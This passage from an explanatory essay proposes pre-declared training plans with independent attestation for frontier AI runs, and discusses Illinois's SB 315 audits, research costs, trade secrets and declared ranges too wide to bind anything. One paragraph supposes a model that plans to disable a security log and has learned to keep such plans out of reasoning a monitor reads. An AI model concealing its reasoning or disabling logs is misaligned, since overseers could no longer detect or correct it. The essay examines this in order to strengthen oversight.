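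But Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a good safety case changes as engineers learn more about the system. They would probably object to a declaration that became a universal recipe. They are wary of separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, since decisions at one stage affect the others. The invented company's hold points would therefore need a reviewer who considers the model's whole history, including any data that came from older models.

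Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable, because a team that must argue for continuing its own run has a motive to look for favourable evidence. The guidelines' call for written dissents before training could help, provided somebody has to answer them.

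The attestation would be most useful as evidence within a safety case. Suppose the invented company argues that its monitor would notice the model planning to disable a security log. The argument depends on the assumption that training had not taught the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning, and an attestation that graders never saw the reasoning would support this assumption. When the company discovers the 6,000 faulty episodes, it loses that support and has to reconsider the argument, even if the monitor's test scores have not changed.

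### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 will require a different sort of audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

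According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied". WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's publication, states that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written when SB 315 was still a bill, adds that the auditor's payment cannot depend on the results.

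This audit covers a company's compliance with a law, so it could find substantial compliance without establishing how the company trained a particular model. An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases could occur between audits.

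### Would it slow research?

OpenAI's experience suggests that stricter controls on training can be expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. This evidence concerns containing and monitoring models, though, and gives little indication of what it would cost to keep to a declaration.

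In the invented run, most of the delay would come from waiting for decisions. If training takes 90 days and each of the seven hold points lasts 12 hours, the company loses 3.5 days, or about 4%. If it also waits a week for approval of the code change and another week for the new grader, the total rises to 17.5 days. The company could reduce this by giving the approver a two-day deadline and preparing trials before the next hold point. The auditor can do most of the checking later without holding up the run.

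Some changes should not have to wait for approval. US drug rules let a company add a test that gives more assurance of quality as soon as it notifies the FDA, and the invented company could add monitoring on the same terms. A new data filter would still need approval because it changes what the model learns.

The declaration also does not need to cover every experiment. DO-178C lets engineers experiment outside the baseline, and an AI company could do the same with models it will never release or use to train other models. If an undeclared experiment produces a model good enough to sell, the auditor can attest to what the records show, but not that the company planned the experiment in advance.

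### Would it expose trade secrets?

A competitor could learn a lot from the exact data mixture or the design of a grader. The company can keep these details private and publish only a fingerprint of the declaration before training starts. The auditor later checks that the confidential declaration matches the fingerprint, so the company cannot rewrite the declaration after seeing the results.

The auditor still needs to read the original. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive information on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board could receive the full report and the public a redacted version. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors more technical information increases the security risk, so the company has a legitimate reason to control how auditors see it.

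A developer could also use secrecy to hide unfavourable findings. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information from a report, but OpenAI can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report an undeclared training run might reasonably keep quiet because of this rule.

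### Would companies choose ranges that bind nothing?

A company could declare that code will make up between 0% and 60% of the training data and that it will update its graders "as appropriate". An auditor could then truthfully confirm that almost any run matched the declaration. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" for a similar failure, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the developer was going to do anyway.

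Drug makers have to justify their ranges with evidence, and an AI company could do the same by training small models with 17%, 20% and 23% code. The results might not hold for a much larger model, but they would at least give the auditor evidence to question. The auditor could also compare the range with the company's previous runs. If the share of code had never moved by more than four points, the company would need a good reason to ask for a range of 60 points.

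Companies will be tempted to choose wide ranges if customers and regulators treat every deviation as a failure. A developer that declares a narrow range and reports two departures would look worse than one that allows itself almost anything and reports none. The attestation should therefore give the width of each important range. A company can usually disclose this without revealing its recipe, since a competitor who learns that code could vary by three points either way still does not know that the target was 20%. For the company with the very wide range, the auditor would sign:

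> The developer kept the share of code within its declared range, which was 60 percentage points wide.
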